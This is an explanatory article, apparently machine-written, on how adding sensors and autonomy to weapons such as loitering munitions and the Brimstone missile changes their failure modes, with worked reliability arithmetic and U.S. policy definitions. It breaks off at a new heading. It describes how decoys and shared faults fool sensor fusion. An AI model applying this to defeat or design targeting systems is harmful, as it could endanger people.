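# How added sensors and autonomy components change the ways military autonomous systems fail

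## Sensors, autonomy and failure in a weapon system

A military autonomous system is a machine, such as a drone, a missile or a gun mount, whose software uses sensor data to carry out part of a task without a person steering each action. The idea predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. Automatic target recognition software has existed since the 1970s, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). Israel has had the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them, since the early 1990s.

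Armed forces keep adding components to these weapons after the first version works, such as a second camera, a navigation aid for when satellite signals fail, or software that detects vehicles in video. Each addition can remove some of the weapon's failure modes (the ways it fails) but can also create new ones. The new ones may be worse, because a weapon that used to get lost may now arrive and hit the wrong target.

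### A loitering munition and three upgrades

A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area, then dives on a target and destroys itself. A hypothetical but ordinary example has a daylight camera, a satellite navigation receiver and a radio link. An operator some kilometres away watches the video, picks a vehicle and orders the dive. The design has three obvious weaknesses. The camera is nearly useless at night, jamming the satellite signals leaves the munition unable to determine its location, and jamming the radio link cuts off the operator.

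The munition's owners then fit three upgrades. A thermal camera records heat instead of visible light. Visual navigation works out the munition's position by comparing pictures of the ground with stored map imagery. A recognition model, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, marks shapes in the video as tanks, trucks or something else.

Such capabilities are already in use. After the data link dropped, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could still pursue a target the operator had selected, according to the July 2026 Just Security essay *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are routine in Ukraine.

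### From sensor to engagement

Boulanin and Verbruggen describe autonomy as sensing, deciding and acting. Sensors gather data, software interprets it, a control system chooses an action, and motors and other moving parts carry it out. A finer breakdown is useful for weapons because the three upgrades affect different parts of this process.

A sensor receives energy from outside (light, heat, a radio signal from a satellite) and outputs measurements, such as a video frame or a time-stamped position. The sensor's quality limits how accurate the data about the surroundings can be. If fog hides a gun barrel from a camera, software that processes the image can only estimate whether a barrel is there.

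Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate of which objects are present and where they are. The example munition hardly needs it with a single camera. With a thermal and a daylight camera, software has to align the two images so that a warm engine in one and a painted hull in the other count as one vehicle. If one camera is misaligned by a degree, the warm spot shifts by about 17 metres at a range of one kilometre, which is enough to place it on the next truck in the column. The benefit of fusion also depends on whether the two cameras tend to be wrong at the same time.

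These estimates arrive many times a second, and each describes a single moment. Tracking software links the ones that seem to belong to the same object and passes on a track, a running record of that object's position, motion and identity. This record lets the munition keep following a tank that drives behind a barn. But if a tank and a tractor go behind the barn together, the software may attach the tank's record to the tractor when they come out.

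Recognition software receives the part of the image around a track and returns a label with a score, such as "tank, 0.87". The score reflects how well the image fits what the model learned in training, and does not necessarily mean there is an 87 per cent chance that a tank is there. Engineers set a threshold above which the software reports a target. Wherever they set it, the software can produce false alarms, where it reports a target that is not there, and missed detections, where it fails to report one that is. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that target recognition got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather, though their finding predates today's models. They also described an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a lion too slightly for people to notice, and the software labelled it a library.

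The engagement decision combines the labelled tracks with the commander's limits on area, time and type of target. It outputs either one designated track with permission to attack, or nothing. The decision rule can be very simple. A landmine, for example, detonates if the weight on it lies between two set values. More elaborate control software weighs the consequences of several actions against a goal, as in an air-to-air missile that works out the most efficient route to its target. Either way, the software does what its programmers wrote, so a sound rule applied to a wrong label produces a wrong attack. In the example munition before its upgrades, the operator watches the video, recognises the target and decides whether to attack.

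Guidance then turns the designated track into commands for the fins and the motor. Terminal guidance is the automatic steering in the last part of the flight, and the seeker is the sensor and processor that find the target and steer the munition to it. Good guidance steers the munition to a tractor mistaken for a tank as precisely as it would to a real tank.

The operator can intervene at several points in this chain, receiving video, symbols and status messages over a radio link and sending back a selection, a confirmation or an order to abort. This depends on the link and on whether the screen shows enough for the operator to notice a problem. Problems are hard to notice because each step passes on far less information than it receives, so an early error looks like a correct result by the end of the chain. For example, millions of pixels are reduced to a box, a label and a confidence score,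 and the display may not show the fog that should have lowered the score.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). The policy's terms are now used in the wider debate, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) gives their current definitions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is still autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

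A semi-autonomous weapon can be highly automated. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to its target, as long as the operator chooses the targets. The example munition therefore remains semi-autonomous with all three upgrades if the recognition model only draws boxes on the operator's screen. If the operator instead sends the same munition, with no change to its components, to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley, it is an autonomous weapon. A type of tank does not qualify as a "specific target group", which has to be a discrete group such as a particular formation of tanks.

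Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on how it is used. According to an essay in Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones could plausibly carry out an entire attack by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each engagement. The same essay identifies a gap in the definition. In one scenario, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

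Because of the word "intended" in the definition, a weapon can also hit something its crew did not select and still count as semi-autonomous. The U.S. Department of Defense classes as semi-autonomous some homing munitions that lock on to a target only after launch. Crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the selected targets are in the seeker's field of search when it switches on. If a bus drives into that field, the weapon may hit the bus.

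These definitions may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, though no revised text appears to have been published by early December. An article in Just Security called for clarifying the directive's existing terms, while writers at CSIS want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the command software that assigns targets to many drones at once.

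### What counts as a failure

The U.S. Department of Defense defines failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or any inability to perform as intended or designed. This is much broader than the everyday sense of a part breaking. The department's list of causes includes malfunctions, coding errors, human error, poor interaction between people and machines, degraded communications, cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals), decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

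A weapon can fail even when every component meets its specification. When the target is a plywood tank with a heater inside, the thermal camera measures the heat correctly, the recognition model classifies the shape as a tank, as it was trained to, and guidance steers the munition into the middle of the turret. An evaluation of the upgrade based on the reliability of its parts would count this strike as a success.

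The term "unintended engagement" is narrower and means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The 2012 wording referred to force "resulting in damage" to such persons or objects, and Human Rights Watch objected that the new wording seems to leave out unintended harm around a properly chosen target. A Pentagon official told the organisation that the aim had been to broaden the term. The rest of the definition weakens the objection somewhat, because it includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, though it does exclude civilian harm within those limits.

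In its directive, the Pentagon asks developers to minimise failure, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It says this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A munition that always aborts when in doubt is very safe but may therefore not be good enough. An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds, and the directive itself gives no figure for an acceptable level. Human Rights Watch argues that never engaging may be right for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control.

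### Failing to strike and striking the wrong thing

A weapon can fail to strike, because it gets lost, finds nothing or aborts, or it can strike something that nobody meant to attack. A crew can often send another munition after one that crashed in a field, but nobody can undo a hit on an ambulance. Failing to strike is not always less serious, though. If a ship's gun misses an incoming missile, the crew may die. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that most weapons able to find and engage targets by themselves were defensive ones, for attacks too fast for a person to answer.

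An upgrade can reduce one of these errors and increase the other. The expected number of wrong strikes is the number of munitions launched, times the share that attack, times the share of attacks that hit the wrong thing. In a made-up example, crews launch 100 of the old munitions. Darkness and jamming stop 60 of them, and 5 per cent of the 40 attacks go wrong, which makes 2 wrong strikes and 38 right ones. With the upgrades, 80 out of 100 attack. If the model also improves the choice of target a little, so that only 4 per cent of attacks go wrong, there are about 3 wrong strikes and 77 right ones. Wrong strikes increase even though a smaller share of attacks go wrong, because twice as many munitions attack. To hold wrong strikes at 2, the upgrades would have to cut the error rate to 2.5 per cent.

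However, a commander who wants 38 targets destroyed now needs only about 50 launches, which reduces the number of wrong strikes to between 1 and 2. The upgrade therefore causes fewer wrong strikes per target destroyed but more per launch. Which measure matters depends on whether the army uses the better munition to fire less or to attack more targets.

The figures also assume that the upgrades do not change the difficulty of each attack, which is doubtful. Many of the attacks that jamming used to prevent now take place without an operator watching. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, a weapon that cannot keep an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits must end it or request further input from the operator. Without a radio link, the weapon can only end the engagement, and it can do so only if its own software detects that it has strayed. If visual navigation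 has matched the wrong village to the map, the software will not detect the error and will not end the attack.

### Two expectations about upgrades

Some analysts, including Bondar and Mande at CSIS, expect better sensing to make a weapon fail less by giving it more reliable inputs. They regard dependence on a continuous link to an operator as the critical weakness of today's drones, because electronic warfare, terrain or distance can cut the link and bring the drone down. They propose putting navigation, target recognition and eventually the choice of attack on board. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) records a similar belief, that autonomous weapons could operate where poor or blocked communications stop other systems. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official tasked with updating the directive for its 2023 edition, adds an argument from incentives. He told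 NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

The opposing expectation is that each addition brings new faults, new interactions between components and new openings for an enemy. Its best-known statement is *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel's (2021) study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). He argues that war zones are harsh, changing and full of people trying to deceive the sensors, so developers struggle to collect data that resemble those conditions, and a system may not perform in use as it did in tests. When UNIDIR released the study, he said that all complex weapons fail, but that the failure modes of autonomous ones are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

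Many of the failures that an upgrade can introduce are foreseeable. Anyone who adds a thermal camera can expect heated decoys, and the Pentagon's definition of failure includes decoys, jamming and spoofing. Holland Michel's argument is stronger for failures caused by interactions between components, such as when a small navigation error points the recognition model at terrain unlike anything in its training images. Testing each component separately would not reveal such a failure, which is one reason the Pentagon's directive requires new testing after changes and, for some modified autonomous weapons, a new approval by senior officials.

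The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bondar and Mande want systematic evaluation of where autonomous systems fail, and Holland Michel's argument allows that an upgraded weapon may do better on average. They disagree about whether the new failures are rarer and milder than the ones the upgrade removes, and whether anyone can find them before an enemy does. To settle that for a given weapon, one would want to count both kinds of error before and after the upgrade, against an opponent trying to cause them. Such counts are hard to get. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its directive to particular weapons. Outsiders have to work largely from published trials, accident investigations and reports from wars.

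## When a second sensor reduces error and when it does not

Once the example munition has a thermal camera as well as a daylight camera, its software needs a rule for when they disagree. The two simplest rules are to fire if either sensor reports a target and to fire only if both do. On a weapon whose operator chooses the targets, the software marks the object on the screen instead of firing, but the arithmetic is the same. Neither rule is better in general. How much a second sensor helps depends mostly on how often both sensors are wrong about the same object.

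### Either sensor or both

Suppose each sensor, with its recognition software, detects 90 per cent of targets and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of other objects. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one sensor does not change the chance of a mistake by the other.

Under "either", the munition misses a target only if both sensors miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time, so it detects 99 per cent of targets. But it also raises a false alarm whenever either sensor does. Both sensors correctly reject a harmless object 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of the time, so the false alarm rate is 9.75 per cent. Under "both", the detection rate falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent and the false alarm rate to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent.

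The share of reports that are correct also depends on how common targets are. If the munition flies over 10,000 objects and 1 in 100 is a valid target, one sensor alone reports 90 of the 100 targets and 495 of the 9,900 other objects, so only about 15 per cent of its reports are correct. The "either" rule reports 99 targets and 965 other objects, which lowers the share to 9 per cent. The "both" rule reports 81 targets and about 25 other objects, which raises it to 77 per cent. Over farmland where only 1 object in 1,000 is a target, about a quarter of the reports under the "both" rule would be correct.

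The better rule depends on which error does more harm. The crew of a ship under missile attack may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. For a munition that circles over a road with civilian traffic, requiring both sensors to agree is the obvious choice, and engineers can recover some of the targets this rule misses by lowering each sensor's threshold. If a lower threshold raised each sensor's detection rate to 95 per cent and its false alarm rate to 10 per cent, the two together would detect about 90 per cent of targets with 1 per cent false alarms. That is the same detection rate as the original single sensor, with a fifth of its false alarms.

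The rules also behave differently when a sensor breaks. If ice covers one camera and it reports nothing, the "both" rule blocks every attack, while the "either" rule still works with the other camera. If a fault makes one camera report a target everywhere, the "either" rule lets the system attack everything. The "both" rule then depends only on the working camera, with its 5 per cent false alarm rate, and the operator's screen may not change. Designers do not always foresee how a part will fail. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Boeing 777 that pitched upwards by itself near Perth in 2005. Its designers had assumed that a failed accelerometer would put out zero volts, but this one put out a high voltage.

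### When both sensors are wrong about the same object

The munition's cameras look at the same object from the same spot at the same moment, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Each sensor still gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless objects, but in this example a fifth of those false alarms have a shared cause, such as burnt-out trucks that are still warm and have a pipe sticking out. The shared cause makes both sensors give a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless objects. Each sensor's other false alarms, on 4 per cent of harmless objects, remain independent and coincide on only 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16 per cent, of objects.

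Joint false alarms therefore rise from 0.25 to about 1.2 per cent. Over the same 10,000 objects, requiring both cameras to agree now produces 81 correct reports and about 115 false alarms, so the share of correct reports falls from 77 to about 41 per cent. Testing each camera separately would not reveal this increase, because each performs exactly as before.

Reliability engineers call one event or weakness that makes several components fail together a common-cause failure. The calculation above is the beta-factor model, one of the oldest ways to estimate its effect. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, set the model out for digital control systems in nuclear power plants. A component's total failure probability Q is the sum of an independent part and a dependent part, and beta (β) is the dependent fraction:

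- dependent part = βQ
- independent part = (1 − β)Q

The probability that two sensors are both wrong is then roughly βQ + ((1 − β)Q)². In the example, Q is 0.05 and β is 0.2. The squared term is so small that βQ exceeds it even when β is low. At β = 0.05, the share of correct reports under the "both" rule is only 63 per cent, against 77 per cent with independent errors, and at β = 0.1 it is 54 per cent. According to NASA's Harry Jones in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (2025), common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures. That figure describes redundant engineering systems in general, and the share may be higher for recognition software that faces an enemy.

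A third sensor allows a majority vote. Downer traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who proposed building a reliable computer from unreliable vacuum tubes by feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave. If each of three independent sensors gives a certain answer with probability p, at least two of them give it with probability 3p² − 2p³. With the same 90 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate as before, two-out-of-three voting detects 97.2 per cent of targets and has a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent, so it beats a single sensor on both counts. The table compares the rules when 1 object in 100 is a target, first with independent errors and then with a fifth of false alarms shared by all the sensors. Missed detections are independent in both cases.

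| Rule | Targets detected | False alarms, independent | Reports that are right | False alarms, a fifth shared | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 5% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Either of two | 99% | 9.75% | 9% | 8.8% | 10% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.25% | 77% | 1.2% | 41% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% | 58% | 1.5% | 40% |

The "either" rule does slightly better when false alarms overlap, because two sensors that raise the same false alarm cause one wrong attack instead of two. Under the stricter rules, the false alarm rate cannot fall below the rate of false alarms that all the sensors share. If the munition had three sensors and attacked only when all three agreed, independent errors would produce false alarms on about 0.01 per cent of harmless objects. If one in five of each sensor's false alarms were shared, the figure would be 1 per cent, and a fourth or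 fifth sensor would not lower it. Jones likewise says of redundancy in general that no number of backups brings the total failure probability below that of the common cause, and that more than two or three identical units usually add little.

Voting also needs software to count the votes, and that software has no backup. A backup would require something else to choose between the two vote counters. Downer notes that engineers hope to make the vote-counting software simpler than the parts it manages, but that it tends to become complex anyway.

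### Measurements with correlated errors

Sensors also output quantities such as range, bearing or position, and fusion software combines these by averaging rather than voting. Take two equally good sensors whose errors each have variance σ² (the average squared error) and correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always match. The variance of their average is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

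Averaging the readings of two equally accurate sensors halves the error variance, σ², if their errors are uncorrelated and leaves it unchanged if their errors are identical. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the variance of the average is 0.9σ², only a tenth less than with one sensor. Software that treats the errors as independent will compute 0.5σ². If each sensor is typically off by 10 metres, the average is typically off by about 9.5 metres, but the software calculates 7.1 metres.

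The average is still slightly more accurate than one sensor. The harm comes from the understated error figure, because other parts of the weapon rely on it. A munition set to abort when its position error exceeds 8 metres would go ahead with the attack. Tracking software uses the same figure to judge whether a new measurement belongs to an existing track, and may reject a measurement that would have corrected the track if the figure is too small. Adding sensors widens the gap between the real and calculated error. With ten sensors at ρ = 0.8, the real error is still about 9.1 metres, but software that assumes the sensors' errors are independent calculates 3.2 metres.

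Errors are often correlated even between sensors on different platforms. Two drones that follow the same tank usually predict its next position from similar assumptions about how tanks move, so when the tank swerves, both predictions are wrong in the same direction. Zarei and Chhabra explain the correlation between tracks from separate sensors by this kind of shared disturbance, and derive formulas for estimating the correlation so that fusion software can allow for it.

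### Counting one report twice

In a network, the correlation between errors can reach 1 without anyone noticing. Suppose drone A detects a tank and estimates its position with an error of 10 metres. It sends the estimate to drone B, which has not detected the tank, and B later sends it back as part of its own picture of the area. If A's software treats this as a second, independent sighting, it averages the two identical positions and halves the variance. If both drones keep doing this, the stated variance halves each time. After ten rounds the stated error is about 30 centimetres, although no sensor has measured the position again.

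One precaution is to label every report with its origin so that each drone can discard repeats. This becomes difficult once the drones share merged estimates instead of raw reports, because each estimate already combines several sources. The lecture notes *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* explain that the usual best estimators, such as the Kalman filter, require fully known correlations, which cannot always be tracked.

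Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for this situation in 1997, called covariance intersection. Each estimate consists of a position x and a covariance matrix P, a table that holds the variance in each direction and the correlation between directions. The method combines two estimates as follows:

- P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹
- x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that makes the combined uncertainty smallest. Standard fusion of independent estimates adds the two inverse matrices in full. Here the weights add up to 1, so combining two copies of the same estimate gives that estimate back. In the two-drone example, the stated error stays at 10 metres however often the drones exchange the estimate.

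Covariance intersection can still benefit from estimates that complement each other. Suppose a radar measures a truck's distance to within 10 metres but its sideways position only to within 100, and a camera on the same line of sight does the reverse. Weighting the two estimates equally (ω = 0.5), covariance intersection gives an error of about 14 metres in both directions. Fusion that assumes the errors are independent would give just under 10 metres, which is correct only if they are.

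The notes call an estimator conservative if the uncertainty it computes is never smaller than the real one. Covariance intersection guarantees this whatever the unknown correlation, provided neither input understates its own error. If both sensors have measured the position of the same decoy, the method will combine their measurements correctly and the munition will still fly to the decoy. The method also loses accuracy when errors are in fact independent, because combining two equally good measurements of a single quantity then gives no improvement over using one. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proves that no other method gives a tighter guaranteed bound for two estimates with completely unknown correlation. For three or more, better methods may exist.

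### What sensors on one weapon share

The sensors on a small munition can fail together for several reasons. They usually run on one battery, and a drop in voltage can restart both cameras mid-approach. Thick fog weakens heat radiation as well as visible light. If one processor runs both recognition models, overheating slows or stops both. Fusion software matches measurements by their time stamps, so if a shared clock jumps by a fifth of a second, the software will misplace a truck driving at 54 kilometres per hour by three metres, whichever sensor detected it.

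Two recognition models can also have the same gaps in their training data. If engineers recorded the training images with both cameras side by side and no tractor with a front loader drove past, neither model has learned to recognize one. An enemy can also fool both cameras with a single decoy. A plywood tank with a heater inside has roughly the right shape for the daylight camera and roughly the right temperature for the thermal one.

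Loss of power, fog and an overheated processor mostly make the sensors miss things, and under the "both" rule the munition then fails to strike. Gaps in training data and decoys can make both sensors report the same wrong object, which the "both" rule does not prevent. An evaluation therefore needs separate β values for shared misses and shared false alarms. Shared misses matter most under the "either" rule. If a fifth of misses have a common cause, the detection rate under that rule falls from 99 to about 97 per cent, so the munition misses more than twice as many targets.

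Copies of the same software are especially likely to fail together. Shorthill and colleagues describe a software failure as a hidden defect plus an input that triggers it. Identical copies contain the same defect, so they fail together if they receive the same triggering input. In Downer's account, the maiden flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 ended this way when a number too large for the guidance software shut down one computer and, within milliseconds, its identical twin. To account for shared defects, Shorthill and colleagues changed a scoring scheme that engineers had developed for hardware. They raised the maximum β from about 0.3 to 0.999 and replaced the score for physical separation with one for how similar the inputs are.

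The people who maintain redundant components can also cause them to fail together. Downer mentions a Lockheed airliner on which the same mechanics serviced all three engines and left the same seals out of each one. Similarly, a technician could misalign both cameras on a munition by using the same faulty tool.

Little is known about β for weapons. *Common-Cause Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of about 30 cases, puts β above 5 per cent for most robots and similar machines whose makers call them redundant. These estimates are rough because they are based on public descriptions of the designs rather than records of failures. The survey also points out that nobody can check a claim of redundancy if the maker does not give a β.

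β, the share of false alarms with a common cause, also changes on a battlefield because the enemy can adapt to the design. The causes that reliability engineers usually study, such as wear or a bad batch of parts, do not adapt. An enemy who learns that a munition needs agreement between a daylight and a thermal camera has a reason to build decoys that fool both, and every such decoy raises β. A value measured before the war may be far too low a year into it.

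### Can redundancy backfire?

In the cases so far where both sensors must agree, adding the second has at worst helped less than expected and caused the system to miss some targets. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that backups can also make a system less safe. The paper is about proposals, made after the attacks of September 2001, to post more guards at American nuclear sites, but it begins with machines.

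Extra engines can keep an airliner flying if one fails, but each also adds a chance of an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Downer illustrates this with deliberately unreliable engines. Each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, 1 failure in 10 is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and a single working engine is enough to fly. The aircraft is lost on 10 per cent of flights with one engine, 2.8 per cent with two, 3.0 per cent with three and 3.9 per cent with four. Two engines are therefore safest in this example, and Boeing reached a similar conclusion with realistic numbers when it gave the 777 two engines.

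Under the "either" rule, a weapon attacks when any one of its sensors detects a target, so each sensor can cause a wrong attack by itself. Under the "both" rule, the sensors must agree, and an added sensor does harm mainly through what it shares with the rest of the weapon, for example by draining the battery or crashing the common processor.

Sagan also described two ways backups change people's behaviour. One is shirking, where guards pay less attention because they count on their colleagues. Similarly, an operator who knows that two sensors have agreed may look at the video less carefully. The other is overcompensation, where people take bigger risks because they feel protected. Sagan's example is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers warned that the cold might stiffen a rubber seal in the booster rocket. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed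 their minds when an official reminded them of a second seal behind the first, but the cold stiffened both. A commander makes the same mistake by sending a two-camera munition into fog that would have ruled out launching the older model.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that his argument is coherent, but not how often real systems behave this way.

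This was also Matthew Bunn's main complaint in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). In Sagan's model of shirking, every additional guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, and the whole force becomes useless at six. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. The force then became much more effective than it ever was in Sagan's model, and never collapsed. Bunn had no public data to test which version was right, so he proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

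The engineers Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais answered the common-cause argument more directly in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* (2009). They calculated how common shared causes have to be before a given number of backups stops being worthwhile, and found that this threshold depends on the number of backups and their cost. They called unqualified criticism of redundancy misguided and argued that engineers should put their effort into finding and reducing the shared causes. Their defence of redundancy holds for the example munition, where "both" is right 41 per cent of the time even when a fifth of false alarms are shared, against 15 per cent for a single sensor.

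To reduce shared causes, Jones recommends parts that use different technologies and come from different manufacturers, with separation, shielding, and no common power supply or control. In *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (2019), which concerns unmanned ships, Gorman and Payne of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory similarly distinguish physical redundancy, where two systems do the same job in the same way, from functional redundancy, where another process meets the same need by different means. Functional redundancy in the munition would mean replacing one of the cameras with a small radar that has its own processor. Fog hardly affects radar, and a plywood tank returns a weaker echo than a steel one. If the change reduced the shared fraction from 20 to 5 per cent and the radar was otherwise as good as the camera, the share of correct reports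 under "both" would rise from 41 to 63 per cent.

Downer reports that experiments have found differently designed backups safer than identical ones, but not as safe as independent ones would be. Design teams with similar training tend to make similar choices and share assumptions about which conditions are normal, so the same unusual conditions cause all their designs to fail. An enemy can also build a decoy that fools both sensors by nailing sheet metal to the plywood. Richard Nero (2025), in *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, calculated that using unlike channels in industrial safety systems lowered the effective β by between 4 and 28 per cent. Reductions of that size would raise the munition's correct reports from 41 per cent to between 42 and 48 per cent, far below the hoped-for 63. Separate batteries and processors also take up weight that a small munition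 needs for fuel or explosives.

An army can measure how independent two sensors' errors are by running both sensors on the same objects and counting the errors they make together. Downer warns that such tests cannot establish the reliability that regulators demand of airliners, around one failure in a billion hours, because joint failures at that level are too rare to observe. This is less of an obstacle with recognition software, which makes mistakes far more often. In a trial with 1,000 harmless objects, the munition's two sensors would produce 2 or 3 joint false alarms if their errors were independent, and about 12 if a fifth of false alarms had a shared cause. The result applies only to the kinds of objects in the trial, so it does not cover decoys that the enemy builds afterwards.

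## Recognising targets with several sensors

How often two sensors are wrong about the same object depends largely on what each one measures. Daylight cameras, thermal cameras, radars and laser seekers are common in weapons that attack ground targets.

### What each sensor measures

A daylight camera records the visible light that objects reflect, and it gives the finest detail of the four sensors. *EGM-Det* (2026), a paper on detecting vehicles from drones, lists texture, colour and structure as the camera's contribution. A red cross painted on a roof will often show up only in its images. The camera fails in darkness, glare, smoke and fog. Netting hides a vehicle from it, and a plywood decoy with the right outline and paint can pass for a real vehicle.

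A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm, so it works at night, but it needs a difference in temperature between an object and its surroundings. Around dawn and dusk, a parked vehicle and the soil around it can become equally warm, which engineers call thermal crossover, and the vehicle fades from the picture. Clouds also block infrared radiation. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports an official's example of a faulty AI-generated attack plan, which assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target in cloudy weather. An enemy can also hide a warm engine under an insulating cover or imitate one with a heater.

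A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. The delay gives the distance, a shift in frequency gives the speed towards or away from the radar, and the strength and spread of the echo roughly indicate size and shape. The radars in small munitions use wavelengths of a few millimetres, which pass through fog, smoke and dust far better than light does. Moving vehicles stand out because of the frequency shift, but a parked truck's echo can be lost among those from walls and rocks. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates joined at right angles, returns an echo as strong as that of a much larger object.

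A semi-active laser seeker steers towards a spot of coded laser light that a soldier, a drone or an aircraft shines on the target. The seeker does not detect vehicles itself, so whoever aims the laser chooses what the weapon hits. That person needs a clear view of the target until impact. Cloud, smoke or dust can hide the spot, and a beam that slips off the edge of a moving truck lands on whatever is behind it.

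### Brimstone

Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile for fast jets. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* reports that the Royal Air Force wanted a weapon that would find enemy tanks by itself, without anyone holding a laser on them. The makers therefore gave it a millimetre-wave radar with a beam only one degree wide. FlightGlobal describes the intended target as massed formations of armoured vehicles. The radar did not have to be very good at telling military vehicles from other large metal objects there, because most such objects in the area would be military.

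The missile entered service in 2005, when Britain was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. The rules of engagement, a commander's instructions on when troops may use force, required a person to watch the target until impact. Nobody could do that with a missile that chose its target by radar after launch. Defense Media Network also gives a technical reason: a school bus full of children looks much like a pickup truck full of insurgents on the missile's radar. This is a journalist's comparison, given without measurements, and a better radar might distinguish the two because a bus is much longer than a pickup. But the distinction that mattered in Afghanistan was between a pickup carrying insurgents and the same model carrying farmers, which no radar could make.

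The radar worked as designed throughout, but the mix of objects in front of it changed. In the earlier arithmetic, the single sensor's reports were correct only about 15 per cent of the time when targets were rare. The same sensor would be right more than 99 per cent of the time if 9 out of 10 objects were targets, as they might be in a tank column.

In May 2008 the air force issued an urgent requirement for a second seeker, and the upgraded missile deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009, according to Army Technology (Defense Media Network puts its entry into service in 2008). Engineers fitted a small laser seeker behind a window in the nose and kept the radar. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023), from the missile's maker, lists three modes:

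- laser only, for stationary targets that return little or no radar echo
- laser and radar together, for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings
- radar only, for firing at several targets at once without further guidance from the crew

The laser seeker supplies less information about the target than the radar does, because it measures only the direction of one bright spot. The missile became usable because that spot marked a target that someone had chosen after looking at it through a much better camera on the aircraft or on the ground. The laser seeker also added a new way to fail, since cloud or smoke that would not affect the radar can hide the spot. The upgrade therefore made some missiles fired in laser mode more likely to miss, but it also made them less likely to select a bus as a target by themselves.

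British aircraft fired more than 120 of the upgraded Brimstone missiles over Libya in 2011, with a reported success rate of 98 per cent. The published figure has no definition of success, but it probably counts missiles that hit the object the crew had marked, whether or not that was the right target. It is also weak evidence of how well the radar mode worked. A mission summary reproduced by Defense Media Network describes the earlier combat shots as single missiles under laser guidance. The first radar-guided salvo used some two dozen missiles against a concentration of armoured vehicles near Sebha. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the missiles had probably hit more, according to the summary. Later versions of Brimstone still combine radar and laser, according to Janes.

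### StormBreaker

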